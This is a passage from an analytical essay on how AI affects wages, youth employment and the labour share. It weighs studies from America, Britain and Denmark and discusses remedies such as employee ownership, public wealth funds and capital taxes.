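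From 2023, real wages in occupations highly exposed to AI grew 6.7 percentage points less in total than in other occupations, so someone who would otherwise earn $50,000 a year earns about $3,300 less. The gap was 10.7 percent in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and too small to distinguish from zero in the best-paid quarter. Edlich and Slok suggest that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

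They found no statistically significant effect on employment, but their estimate, a fall of about 6 percent, is very imprecise. It is nearly as large as the estimate for pay, and the margin of error runs from a fall of 21 percent to a rise of 11 percent. Exposed occupations could have lost many jobs without this study detecting it, so the headline of The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls* draws a sharper contrast between pay and jobs than the estimates support.

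### Why the pay gap may not be due to AI

Only 11 of the 321 occupations count as highly exposed. Ben Zipperer, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, told CNBC that AI could well be pushing down some wages but that the sample is too small to be convincing, according to 凤凰网.

The result also depends heavily on the definition of "highly exposed". The pay gap is 6.7 percent when the cutoff is 50 percent of tasks, but only 1.9 percent when the cutoff is 40 percent. At a cutoff of 60 percent, the gap is 1.7 percent and not statistically significant. If AI were causing the gap, the strictest definition should probably produce the largest gap.

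Edlich and Slok also list changes for individual occupations, apparently from 2022 to 2024. The five most exposed occupations don't fit their conclusion well.

| Occupation | Tasks done with Claude | Change in employment | Change in average real pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 75% | −17.2% | −6.1% |
| Customer service representatives | 70% | −5.3% | +2.6% |
| Data entry keyers | 67% | −14.0% | +3.2% |
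| Medical records specialists | 67% | +0.1% | +2.1% |
| Market research analysts | 65% | +7.8% | +2.1% |
| Average of all 321 occupations | 17% | +1.5% | +0.4% |

Real pay rose faster than average in four of the five occupations, including customer service, which employs nearly half of the highly exposed workers. Employment fell in three. If these four occupations contributed to the pay gap, their pay must have fallen behind either before 2022 or in 2025.

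The breakdown by pay level is even less reliable. The same method implies that employment in exposed jobs in the second-lowest quarter of the pay scale fell by about 41 percent relative to other jobs, which is hard to believe. It would be inconsistent to accept the 10.7 percent pay gap among the lowest paid but ignore the 41 percent fall.

Pay in exposed jobs can also fall behind because it is rising faster elsewhere. Zipperer's example is that cheaper software leaves companies with more money to spend on other workers. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* points out that data centre construction has increased demand for electricians and builders, whose work is barely exposed to AI. If programmers' pay rises by 2 percent and electricians' by 6 percent, programmers' pay growth lags by 4 percentage points, even though they earn more than before.

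Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, and their demand for programmers cooled afterwards. This would probably have hurt programmers' pay and job prospects even without AI. Acemoglu sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has significantly changed pay in any industry or group. A Dallas Fed analysis from February 2026 found no direct link between pay and AI exposure overall, but it found signs of pressure on pay in occupations that require little experience.

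### The same pattern in Britain, starting before ChatGPT

The economist Pedro Serôdio found a similar pay gap in Britain, in an April 2026 report for the Centre for British Progress, a think tank. Among the 412 occupations he studied, pay has grown more slowly since 2019 in the more exposed ones, TechRound reports. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it can't have started this trend.

Edlich and Slok's method could make such a trend look like an effect of AI. Suppose that from 2019, pay in exposed occupations falls another 1.4 percent behind other pay each year, and that ChatGPT makes no difference. Exposed pay is then 1.75 percent behind on average from 2015 to 2022, and 8.4 percent behind from 2023 to 2025. A before-and-after comparison would show a relative fall of almost 6.7 points. The British result makes the American result much less persuasive, though it doesn't prove that this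 happened in the United States.

Serôdio's explanation is weak productivity growth combined with a rising minimum wage, Esther Smith (2026) reports in *The AI wage premium hit 62%*, an article for a magazine about working life. A higher minimum wage raises the pay of cleaners and waiters, whose work is less exposed to AI, so office workers' pay seems to grow slowly by comparison.

The findings of the two studies also differ on who lost most. In Britain, slow pay growth was most marked among the better paid, but Edlich and Slok found no significant gap for them. A review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found that most measures of exposure are highest for well-paid jobs. If AI slowed pay growth mainly in those jobs, it would narrow the gap between high and low earners.

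British employment figures show no sign of large job losses. Serôdio's *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?*, which uses data up to March 2026, finds that employment grew between 1.7 and 6.1 percent faster in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure after ChatGPT's release. But the highly exposed occupations, which include coders and analysts, were already growing faster before the release, so the comparison is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, just as the pay gap is weak evidence that it lowers wages.

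The same problem affects data on job advertisements. Bloomberg Law's *AI Wrongly Blamed for Britain's Job Losses, Analysis Suggests* (2026) reports that British vacancies in jobs exposed to AI were already falling before ChatGPT. They fell further just after its release but have risen since summer 2024, even though AI has become far more capable.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

The strongest evidence that AI has affected employment concerns people aged 22 to 25. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, up to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

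Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent, while the number in the three less exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. The most exposed jobs therefore had 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had also grown by 10 percent. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 percent. Older workers in exposed jobs show no comparable gap.

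Most of this is a shift between occupations rather than a fall in the total number of young people at work. For every 100 young workers in November 2022, about 57 were in the more exposed occupations and 43 in the rest. By June 2026 the numbers were roughly 51 and 47, a total of 98. Total employment in the companies studied rose by about 6 percent over the same period, so young people still did worse than their older colleagues.

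The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them. This would help explain why AI has had so little visible effect on unemployment. A company can employ fewer junior analysts without laying anyone off, and the graduates it doesn't hire may study for longer or take other work instead of becoming unemployed.

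The gap is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured this from records of how people use Claude. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 10 percent for each standard deviation by which an occupation's use of AI leaned towards automation. The effect shrinks with age and is close to zero for workers over 40. This pattern is the best reason to suspect AI is a cause, because most other explanations don't predict it.

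Brynjolfsson and colleagues found an effect on jobs and hardly any on pay, which conflicts with the Apollo study's finding of an effect on pay but not on jobs. Among people who stayed with the same employer, base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, and this was not specific to the young. Their data leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, so the study would have missed any cuts to those.

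Lower hiring of young people can't explain Apollo's pay gap either. Young workers are usually the lowest paid in an occupation, so having fewer of them tends to raise its average pay, as may have happened with accounting clerks.

### Other reasons why young people may be struggling

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, and their later decline is partly a return to normal. Young people's employment in the most exposed group has fallen by about 30 percentage points from its mid-2020 peak, relative to the least exposed group. The first 13 points only reversed the boom. The other 17 came after late 2022 and took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level.

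Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Exposed jobs employ more graduates, and something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups falls from 18 to 9 percentage points. The smaller figure could understate AI's effect, since AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

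The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 percentage points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey result is compatible with no gap. ADP's clients tend to be larger companies, so young people might have found similar work at smaller ones, or large companies might have adopted AI first.

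Remote work may also have contributed to the fall in junior hiring. New staff learn less when their colleagues are at home, and experienced workers need more time to supervise them, so companies may prefer to hire people who need no training. Jobs that suit remote work are often also the most exposed to AI. Serôdio's *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* describes research by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, who found that the junior share of new hires has fallen by 8 to 11 percentage points since 2019 in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they accounted for both remote work and AI exposure, remote work still predicted the fall but AI exposure no longer did.

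Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method as Lambert and Schindler to the payroll records and found that AI exposure still mattered. Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job advertisements, so the difference in data probably explains the disagreement. Neither study settles the question, and both causes could be contributing. In Britain, the steepest falls in employment among 16- to 24-year-olds have been in industries such as retail, hospitality and transport, where AI can do relatively little.

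Even if AI caused the whole American gap, it would have little effect on the national unemployment rate. If 8 in every 100 workers are aged 22 to 25, and 57 percent of those are in the more exposed occupations, a 19 percent shortfall would amount to slightly less than 1 job for every 100 workers. Unemployment would rise by about one percentage point if none of those affected found other work, and by much less if most did.

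### What broader studies can detect

In October 2025, the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, published *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025), which measures changes in the mix of occupations in America. The measure is the percentage of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the mix of November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. If 2 in every 100 workers had moved from clerical work to care, the measure would be 2 percent. By this measure, the mix was changing only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and the change had sped up before ChatGPT's release.

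This method would reveal a collapse in office employment but miss a general fall in pay. It could also miss job losses spread evenly across occupations, because each occupation's share of employment would stay the same. And national surveys include too few young workers in each occupation to measure their prospects precisely.

Danish records allow a more precise test, since they show what each person earns. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official data on pay and hours. They found no effect of chatbots on hours and could rule out an effect on earnings of more than about 1 percent. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time on average, but only 3 to 7 percent of the productivity gain went into higher pay. If a worker on $50,000 a year produces an extra $1,500 of value, that means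 a raise of roughly $45 to $105.

The Danish study is good evidence that chatbots had not changed the pay or hours of existing workers by 2024. It can't show how many jobs employers decided not to advertise, and it came too early to measure the effect of AI agents that can work alone for hours. Denmark's strong unions and generous benefits might also have made the effect smaller than it would be elsewhere.

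Some of the evidence from Australia comes from a survey that asked companies there and in the United States, Britain and Germany how AI had affected their employment over three years. The average reported effect was close to zero in all four countries, according to Serôdio. British companies reported an average fall of 0.14 percent, or one or two jobs in a company with 1,000 employees. Managers should know about layoffs they ordered because of AI, but they may not know how many people they would have hired without it, and they can't easily see jobs lost at a competitor or a supplier.

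The New York Fed's August 2026 survey suggests that companies using AI are more likely to retrain staff than dismiss them. *AI Is Retraining Workers, Not Replacing Them* (Slok, 2026) reports that 34 percent of service firms using AI were retraining workers because of it, while 4 percent reported layoffs. Among manufacturers using AI, 22 percent were retraining workers and none reported layoffs. These figures count companies, not workers, so a bank that dismisses 5,000 people counts the same as a café that dismisses one. The survey also covers only one region.

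Low layoff figures would be misleading if companies cut jobs mainly by not replacing people who leave. Diane Gherson, a former head of human resources at IBM, told The Next Web that companies are doing this in low-wage jobs with high turnover. The same article cites official figures showing that employment fell 0.2 percent across 18 occupations exposed to AI while total employment grew 0.8 percent. This one-point gap is consistent with Gherson's account but too small to distinguish AI from other causes.

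Studies that compare companies contradict one another. Two Harvard economists found that junior employment fell by 9 percent within six quarters at American companies that adopted AI, while senior employment held up. Researchers at the payments firm Ramp and the data firm Revelio Labs studied 21,600 companies and found that the heaviest users of AI increased their staff by about 10 percent relative to companies that hadn't adopted it. Growing companies may be more willing to buy new tools, so the second result doesn't show that AI creates jobs. Even if AI did lead those companies to hire, they might be taking business, and therefore jobs, from their rivals.

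### Why helping novices may not narrow pay gaps

The results of several experiments are more hopeful, because AI helped the least skilled workers most. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. In the 2023 version of *Generative AI at Work*, agents with the assistant resolved 14 percent more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 34 percent, but the most experienced hardly improved.

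Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals writing tasks and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT finished about 40 percent faster, their work was 18 percent better on average, and the gap between strong and weak writers narrowed. In an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, AI raised the quality of work by 43 percent for those who started below average and by 17 percent for those who started above it.

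AI sometimes helps stronger workers more than weaker ones. When researchers gave small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser, already successful owners did about 15 percent better, while struggling ones did about 8 percent worse. The owners had to decide which advice to follow, which took judgement that some lacked, whereas a support agent can often just send the answer the AI suggests.

When AI makes workers' output more equal, their pay may not become more equal. Suppose a novice support agent resolves 2 problems an hour and an expert resolves 3. With AI, the novice resolves 2.68 and the expert still resolves 3, so the expert's lead falls from 50 to 12 percent. A company with ten of each could then resolve nearly 57 problems an hour instead of 50. If customers still bring only 50 an hour, the company needs two or three fewer novices. Pay may become more equal among the remaining workers,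 but the people the company no longer hires have to find other work, which may pay less.

Pay could also become less equal once AI can work alone. Suppose it learns to resolve 2.6 problems an hour without help. A novice working with it would add only 0.08 problems an hour, while an expert would add 0.4, five times as much. With AI's help, the two would produce almost the same amount, but the company would have far more reason to pay for the expert. The experiments couldn't show this because they measured what people produced with AI, not what AI could have produced alone.

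The experiments also compare people within one job, but much inequality is between occupations or between workers and owners. If a call centre's novices and experts became equally productive and the company kept nearly all of the gain, pay within the call centre would become more equal, but the gap between workers and owners would widen. Only a small share of productivity gains reached Danish workers' pay, which is consistent with this, though customers could also have benefited through lower prices or better service.

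### American jobs and pay in late 2026

The American unemployment rate fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, and revisions lowered the job counts for the previous two months by a combined 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

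Unemployment fell because people left the labour force, not because more of them found work. Rainey (2026) notes in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force shrank by 178,000 in November and by a million over the year. As earlier sections explained, the unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work. But even if all million had given up, counting them as unemployed would raise the rate only to about 4.6 percent. Many had probably retired, and lower immigration may also have reduced the labour force.

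The economists Rainey quotes disagree about what the figures mean. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", because employers can't add many jobs when nearly everyone who wants one already has one. But a severe shortage of workers should push up wages, as it did after the pandemic. Hourly pay instead rose 3.0 percent in the year to November while prices rose about 3.7 percent, so real pay fell by roughly 0.7 percent.

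In February, real pay was 1.2 percent higher than a year earlier, but by May it was 0.8 percent lower, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Part of this weakness could come from a change in the mix of jobs, since technology and professional firms have been cutting staff while lower-paid industries such as hospitality and health care did much of the hiring earlier in the year. But the employment cost index, which largely removes the effect of such shifts, also shows real wages falling 0.4 percent in the year to June.

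AI didn't necessarily cause the fall in real pay, because faster inflation lowers everyone's real pay until wages catch up, whether or not a machine can do their work. AI has also created jobs for now. Manufacturers added 13,000 jobs in November, helped by investment in AI, and construction companies added 8,000.

So far, the data support concerns about pay and inequality more than concerns about mass unemployment, mostly because mass unemployment hasn't happened. Real wages are falling and workers' share of output is at a record low, while nearly everyone looking for work has a job. But no one has shown that AI is widening pay gaps. The best evidence of an effect of AI is still the shortage of entry-level jobs. That shortage will increase inequality if young people keep finding other work at lower pay, and unemployment if it spreads to older workers or the other jobs run out.

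## How income moves from workers to owners

The argument's fifth premise is that the owners of the machines gain. As machines take over more work, a larger share of national income goes to the people who own machines, land and companies, so the effect on most households depends on how much of these they own.

### Freeman's replacement robot

In an article for IZA World of Labor, Richard Freeman imagines a robot good enough at someone's job to replace them and bring in their current pay. A worker who owns the robot keeps that income and no longer has to work. If someone else owns it, the owner collects the income and the worker has to look for another job, probably at lower pay. Freeman concludes that ownership matters more than which skills machines replace or how fast the machines improve.

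Freeman gives an example from his own profession, in which a university replaces its mathematics lecturers with a popular video course. A lecturer who owns rights to the video or shares in the company that made it benefits, while one who owns neither might end up marking exams for less money. Freeman expects people to go on finding work, so he worries less about lost jobs than about the owners receiving "the vast bulk of the benefits".

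In the experiment, the robot keeps earning the worker's old pay, which may not last. The office cleaner in earlier examples earns $18 an hour, or $36,000 for 2,000 hours a year. A $30,000 robot that works as fast, without a supervisor, costs $7 an hour including its purchase price, so its first owner makes $11 an hour. Once manufacturers have built plenty of these robots, competition pushes the price of cleaning down until owners earn only an ordinary return, which at 5 percent is $1,500 a year per robot.

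A cleaner who owned one robot would still lose most of their income, although cleaning would be cheaper for everyone. The large, lasting incomes would go to owners of things that competitors can't easily copy, such as land, energy supplies, scarce chips or a company with few rivals. To protect their incomes, workers would need to own a share of capital as a whole, not just the machines that replace them.

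### What a falling labour share does to inequality

Suppose the best-off tenth of a country's people receive 30 percent of all wages and 70 percent of all capital income, while the poorer half receive 20 percent of wages and 2 percent of capital income. If *s* is the labour share, the best-off tenth's share of all income is 0.3*s* + 0.7(1 − *s*).

| Labour share | Top tenth's share of income | Poorer half's share of income |
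|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46% | 12.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 66% | 3.8% |

Wage inequality is the same in every row. The top tenth's share rises only because capital income, most of which goes to them, makes up more of the country's income. If they received 30 percent of capital income, as they do of wages, their share of all income would stay at 30 percent however far the labour share fell.

Whether the poorer half become poorer in absolute terms depends on growth. If the labour share falls from 60 to 10 percent, total income has to rise about 3.4-fold to keep their income from falling. If total income rises tenfold, their income triples while that of the top tenth increases 14-fold. The average person in the top tenth would then have 87 times the income of the average person in the poorer half, up from 18 times.

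### Workers' share of American income

American workers received 52.8 percent of the value of what businesses produced in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the third-quarter share, 53.0 percent, was also the lowest on record, so the Bureau had presumably revised the second-quarter figure upwards.

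By another measure, workers' share of income is even lower. In the third quarter, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, which is all the income that production in the country generates. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which this share is below half.

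The Bureau's headline figure covers businesses outside farming, which produce about three quarters of GDP, and includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn from their own work. The income measure covers the whole economy, including government and the value homeowners get from living in their own homes, but counts only employees' pay as workers' income.

Suppose production generates $100 of income. Businesses account for $76, of which $36 goes to employees and $4 pays the self-employed for their work. Government, charities and housing account for the other $24, of which $14 goes to employees. The Bureau's method gives a labour share of 53 percent (40 out of 76), and the income method gives 50 percent (50 out of 100). Both measures are now at record lows, but the fact that one is below half has no special significance, because the level depends on the method.

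Both measures also count the money companies need to replace worn-out equipment as income for capital. Suppose a company produces $100 of value, pays $60 in wages and spends $10 on replacements. Workers get two thirds of the $90 left after replacements. If the company switches to computer chips that wear out quickly, replacements might rise to $19 and wages fall to $54. The measured labour share would drop from 60 to 54 percent, even though workers would still get two thirds of what is left after replacements. Heavy spending on data centres could therefore make the official figures somewhat overstate the shift of income from workers to owners.

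Pay rose by the Bureau's measure even as workers' share fell. In the year to the third quarter, hourly compensation rose 1.0 percent after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.1 percent. The rise in compensation seems to conflict with the fall in real hourly earnings described in the previous section. The two measures differ partly because compensation includes benefits and bonuses, which the earnings figures leave out and which go disproportionately to the well paid.

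### Who owns American wealth

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, linked workers' share of national income to the ownership of wealth in a speech at Yale on November 12, 2026. He said that this share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The fall sped up after the pandemic and was particularly steep over the past year. Changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital explain only part of the decline.

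Barr used the central bank's 2025 survey of household finances, published in October, to describe who owns the country's wealth.

| Group | Share of household wealth |
|---|---|
| Richest 10% | Nearly 75% |
| Richest 1% | About 33% |
| Richest 0.1% | About 17% |
| 400 richest people | Roughly 4% (3% in 2022) |
| Poorer half | About 2% |

The figure for the top tenth is uncertain. In July, the Federal Reserve (2026) published a figure of 59 percent, apparently from different data. In both sources, the poorer half own less than 3 percent.

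The median household has $215,000 in wealth, while a household needs $16.3 million to be in the top 1 percent. Many families in between own a home, but houses have gained value more slowly than businesses. The 40 percent of households between the median and the top 10 percent own only 17 percent of publicly traded shares, so a rise in company profits does little for them.

Barr said that if AI companies keep competing, AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", like the internet, and small businesses could use it to acquire skills they can't now afford. If a handful of companies win, he said, the gains will go mainly to their owners. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) adds that he has seen relatively little displacement of workers so far, so his concern about owners doesn't depend on mass unemployment.

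### Why automation may not be the main cause

The fall in the labour share is good evidence that owners have gained, but weaker evidence that machines are the reason. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the latest fall largely predate the AI boom. Earlier automation could still have contributed. Barr lists three explanations: technology, the dominance of many industries by fewer companies, and workers' reduced bargaining power. Economists have also proposed globalisation and demographic change.

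The growth of dominant companies can lower the labour share even if no company automates work or cuts pay. Suppose half of an industry's output comes from small firms that pay 70 percent of it to workers, and half from large firms that pay 40 percent. The industry's labour share is 55 percent. If the large firms grow to 70 percent of output, the labour share falls to 49 percent.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's finding that much of the measured rise in capital's share came from housing and from companies raising prices further above their costs, not from productive equipment. But the Bureau's measure of labor's share leaves out owner-occupied homes, so housing can't explain much of its record low.

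Part of the recent fall in the labour share may be temporary. The share drops whenever businesses' prices rise faster than their labour costs per unit of output. In the Bureau's September figures, prices had risen 4.7 percent over the year and labour costs per unit only 1.4 percent. Fortune attributes the inflation of spring and summer 2026 to oil. When oil prices rise, an oil company earns far more from the same staff, so the labour share falls without any new machines.

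The data are therefore stronger evidence that owners are gaining than that automation is the reason. The cause would be clearer under full automation. In Restrepo's model, for example, the labour share tends towards zero because output grows with compute while wages don't.

### How automation raises the return on wealth

Owners can gain by having more capital or by earning more on the capital they have. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) concentrates on the second. In many economic models, a higher return makes people save more, and the additional capital eventually brings the return back down. Workers then receive most of the long-run gain from automation, as under Simon's condition. In *Uneven Growth*, savings don't grow enough to fully reverse the rise, so automation permanently raises the return on wealth. This leaves less of the gain for wages, which can stagnate even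 as the economy grows.

A higher return also concentrates wealth, because fortunes grow faster before families lose or divide them. In a simplified example, all families start with the same wealth, and their fortunes grow 2 percent a year faster than the economy. Each year 4 percent of families lose their fortune, through bad luck, overspending or division among heirs, and return to the starting amount. In the long run, the fraction of families with more than *x* times the starting amount is *x*<sup>−*p*/*g*</sup>, where *p* is the yearly chance of losing the fortune and *g* is its yearly growth in excess of the economy's.

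With these numbers, 1 percent of families have more than ten times the starting amount, and the richest 1 percent own 10 percent of all wealth. If automation raises the return by one percentage point and families reinvest the gain, *g* becomes 3 percent and the richest 1 percent eventually own 32 percent. Such large fortunes take decades to build up, so wealth could keep getting more concentrated long after the return stopped rising.

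Moll, Rachel and Restrepo's full model, applied to the United States over about 40 years, produced a rise in the return to wealth similar to the actual one, and weak income growth for people at the bottom and in the middle. They attributed the fall in the labour share to automation, so if dominant companies or weaker unions caused much of that fall, the model overstates the effects of automation.

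### When a smaller share means higher pay

The economists David Autor and B.N. Kausik reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Resolving the automation paradox*. Automation raises the average wage if output grows proportionally more than the labour share falls. Autor and Kausik prove that, under fairly general conditions, the labour share that maximises the wage depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. When the actual share is above that level, more automation raises wages.

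They estimate that the labour share is too high in all 12 industrialised countries they studied. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the labour share raises the average wage by about 2.4 percent. If an hour of work produces $100 of output and the labour share is 60 percent, the wage is $60. Automation that cuts the share to 57 percent, a fall of 5 percent, would then raise the wage by 12 percent to about $67. Output would have to reach about $118 an hour, and owners' income would rise from $40 to about $51, or 27 percent, which is more than twice the percentage gain for workers.

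By this method, the falling labour share accounts for about 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In the other 11 countries the share rose slightly after 1995, which held wages back a little.

The result holds only if companies compete. Autor and Kausik acknowledge that if companies gain a larger share by using market power, they pay workers less and output doesn't rise to make up for it. Their estimate also depends on the logarithm of capital per hour of work, measured in dollars. Measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead would make that logarithm negative and could reverse the result, so the 2.4 percent figure deserves little confidence.

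Even if the estimate is right, it applies only to small changes from today's economy. In Autor and Kausik's model, the wage is zero when the labour share is zero, so beyond some point further automation has to lower pay unless enough new capital offsets it. A lower labour share could be good for the average worker in the next decade and still be a bad sign about full automation. Autor and Kausik expect inequality to rise in either case, because few people own much capital.

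### Would people prosper without wages?

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was probably wrong about the past, because capital used to need workers. Extra hammers are worth little when there aren't enough workers to use them, and they make those workers more valuable. When the rich saved more, their returns therefore fell and other people's wages rose.

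Under full automation, machines supply labour as well as tools, so a shortage of workers no longer limits how far the rich can grow their fortunes by investing. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing, and the descendants of the most patient and skilful investors to eventually own nearly everything.

Small differences in how families save and invest would be enough to create large gaps in wealth. Suppose two families each have $100,000. One invests well and spends little, so its fortune grows by 8 percent a year and reaches about $4.7 million after 50 years. The other's grows by 3 percent a year and reaches about $440,000, leaving the first family about 11 times as rich. Today the second family could narrow the gap in income by working more or training for a better job, but it couldn't do that in an economy without wages.

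In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to the essay, economist Brian Albrecht (2026) points out that such scenarios involve many separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. Wear matters a great deal. If machines earn 20 percent of their value a year but lose 15 percent to wear, their owners' wealth can grow by only 5 percent a year.

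In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) agree that wages will collapse, possibly below subsistence, but they expect most people to be vastly better off. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. The essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers and the statement that "our goal is to realize this future as soon as possible". Mechanize has a commercial interest in people welcoming full automation, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

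People receive investment income, rent and government payments as well as wages. Some argue that an economy with trillions of digital workers and robots would be so rich that even small savings could support a comfortable retirement. Governments have also redistributed more as countries have become richer. Social spending has risen from less than a tenth of GDP in the early 20th century to between 15 and 35 percent in developed countries today.

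Barnett and colleagues suggest that after full automation, all of humanity could live like the citizens of Qatar, with machines in place of the migrants who make up about 94 percent of the country's workforce. Qatari citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. But they are well off because they have a legal claim on the income of a state with enormous gas reserves. The migrants live in the same rich economy without that claim, and most are far from rich. The example shows that people can prosper without doing most of the work, but only if they have a secure right to part of the income.

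The point about small savings depends on their size. Barr's figures imply that the poorer half of American households have roughly $55,000 each on average, which would yield $2,750 a year at 5 percent. If the income from every asset rose tenfold along with the economy, they would receive $27,500, enough for a modest life at today's prices. The median household, with $215,000, would receive more than $100,000. But much of this wealth is in homes and cars, whose value might not rise with AI companies' profits. Many households also have almost nothing. In another central bank survey, 31 percent of respondents lacked the cash for an emergency expense of $500 or more.

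Those people would depend on the government. Barnett and colleagues calculate that if American output and tax revenue rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. For about 270 million adults, this would cost some $40 trillion, or about 12 percent of the larger GDP. Developed countries already spend a larger share of GDP on social programmes, so such an economy could afford it.

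Tax revenue wouldn't automatically rise with output. The American federal government now raises most of its money from income and payroll taxes, which people pay mainly on their wages. If wages collapsed, it would have to tax capital far more heavily to maintain its revenue. Barnett and colleagues expect voters to secure redistribution, since the rich have never managed to abolish it. But their evidence comes from a period when governments and companies needed people's work, and when the rich owned a smaller share of the economy than they would after full automation.

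The two essays disagree less than they seem to. Trammell and Patel focus mainly on how unequal people would be, and Barnett and colleagues on how well people would live. Both essays are consistent with a world where everyone has $150,000 a year and a few families own whole planets. Their main disagreement is about politics. *Life after work* makes a strong case that full automation could make everyone rich, but a much weaker case that this would happen.

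### Spreading the ownership of capital

Freeman's preferred remedy is employee ownership, through company shares, share options or profit-sharing. He cites evidence that companies that give workers such a stake perform better on average, and names the retailer John Lewis, the Spanish cooperative Mondragon and Google as examples. This may be partly because successful companies can better afford to share their profits.

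Employee ownership would replace only a small part of most people's wages. Suppose a company pays 100 workers $40,000 each and makes a profit of $1 million. Machines that cost $1 million a year then replace them all, and the profit rises to $4 million. If the workers own 30 percent of the company, they receive $12,000 each. They would need to own the whole company to replace their wages, and even then their income would fall once competitors bought the same machines and cut their prices.

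Employee ownership also leaves out people who work for governments, for small firms or not at all, and those who start looking for a job after companies have stopped hiring. Employees who invest in their own company could lose their savings and their job together. Freeman also mentions pension funds and other collective savings, which offer better protection because they spread the risk across many companies.

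A **public wealth fund** can include everyone. The state acquires shares in many companies and pays out the returns or spends them on public services. Autor and Kausik cite Norway, which invests its oil revenue in such a fund. In the earlier example, where the labour share is 10 percent, a fund that pays everyone an equal dividend would have a large effect.

| Share of capital that the fund owns | Top tenth's share of income | Poorer half's share of income |
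|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 55% | 12.4% |
| 40% | 44% | 21.1% |

If the fund held a fifth of all capital, the poorer half would receive almost the same 12.8 percent of income as they did when the labour share was 60 percent. The fund would need nearly two fifths of all capital to bring the top tenth's share of income back to 46 percent.

Norway built its fund from oil that the state largely controlled, but most governments would have to raise taxes, borrow or require companies to hand over some shares. They would do better to start early, before investors expect full automation and bid up share prices. A fund this large would give politicians power over much of the economy, and a future government could spend it or reserve the dividends for its supporters.

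A 20 percent tax on capital income, shared equally, would initially produce the same distribution as a fund that owned 20 percent of all capital. If owners reinvest a return of 10 percent a year, capital grows about 17-fold in 30 years. If the tax takes a fifth of that return and people spend it as they receive it, capital grows by 8 percent a year, or about tenfold over the same period. People would still be much richer than now, but a fund that reinvested part of its returns would slow growth less.

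A tax on large fortunes acts directly on the concentration of wealth. In the example based on *Uneven Growth*, an annual tax of one percentage point would cancel the rise in returns, and the richest 1 percent's share would eventually fall from 32 back to 10 percent. But owners can move their money to countries that don't tax it, so Trammell and Patel, quoted by Albrecht, consider a global, progressive tax on capital "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme". Governments have trouble agreeing even on much smaller taxes. Land is easier to tax because owners can't move it abroad, and it could become a major source of income if machines made it scarce.

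A **robot tax** applies only to machines that replace workers. For any one job, it can protect the worker or raise money, but not both. If a machine costs $14 an hour and a cleaner earns $18, a $5 tax makes the machine more expensive than the cleaner. The cleaner keeps the job, but the government collects nothing and the economy loses a saving of $4 an hour. If the machine's cost later falls to $2, the same tax raises $5 an hour but no longer saves the job.

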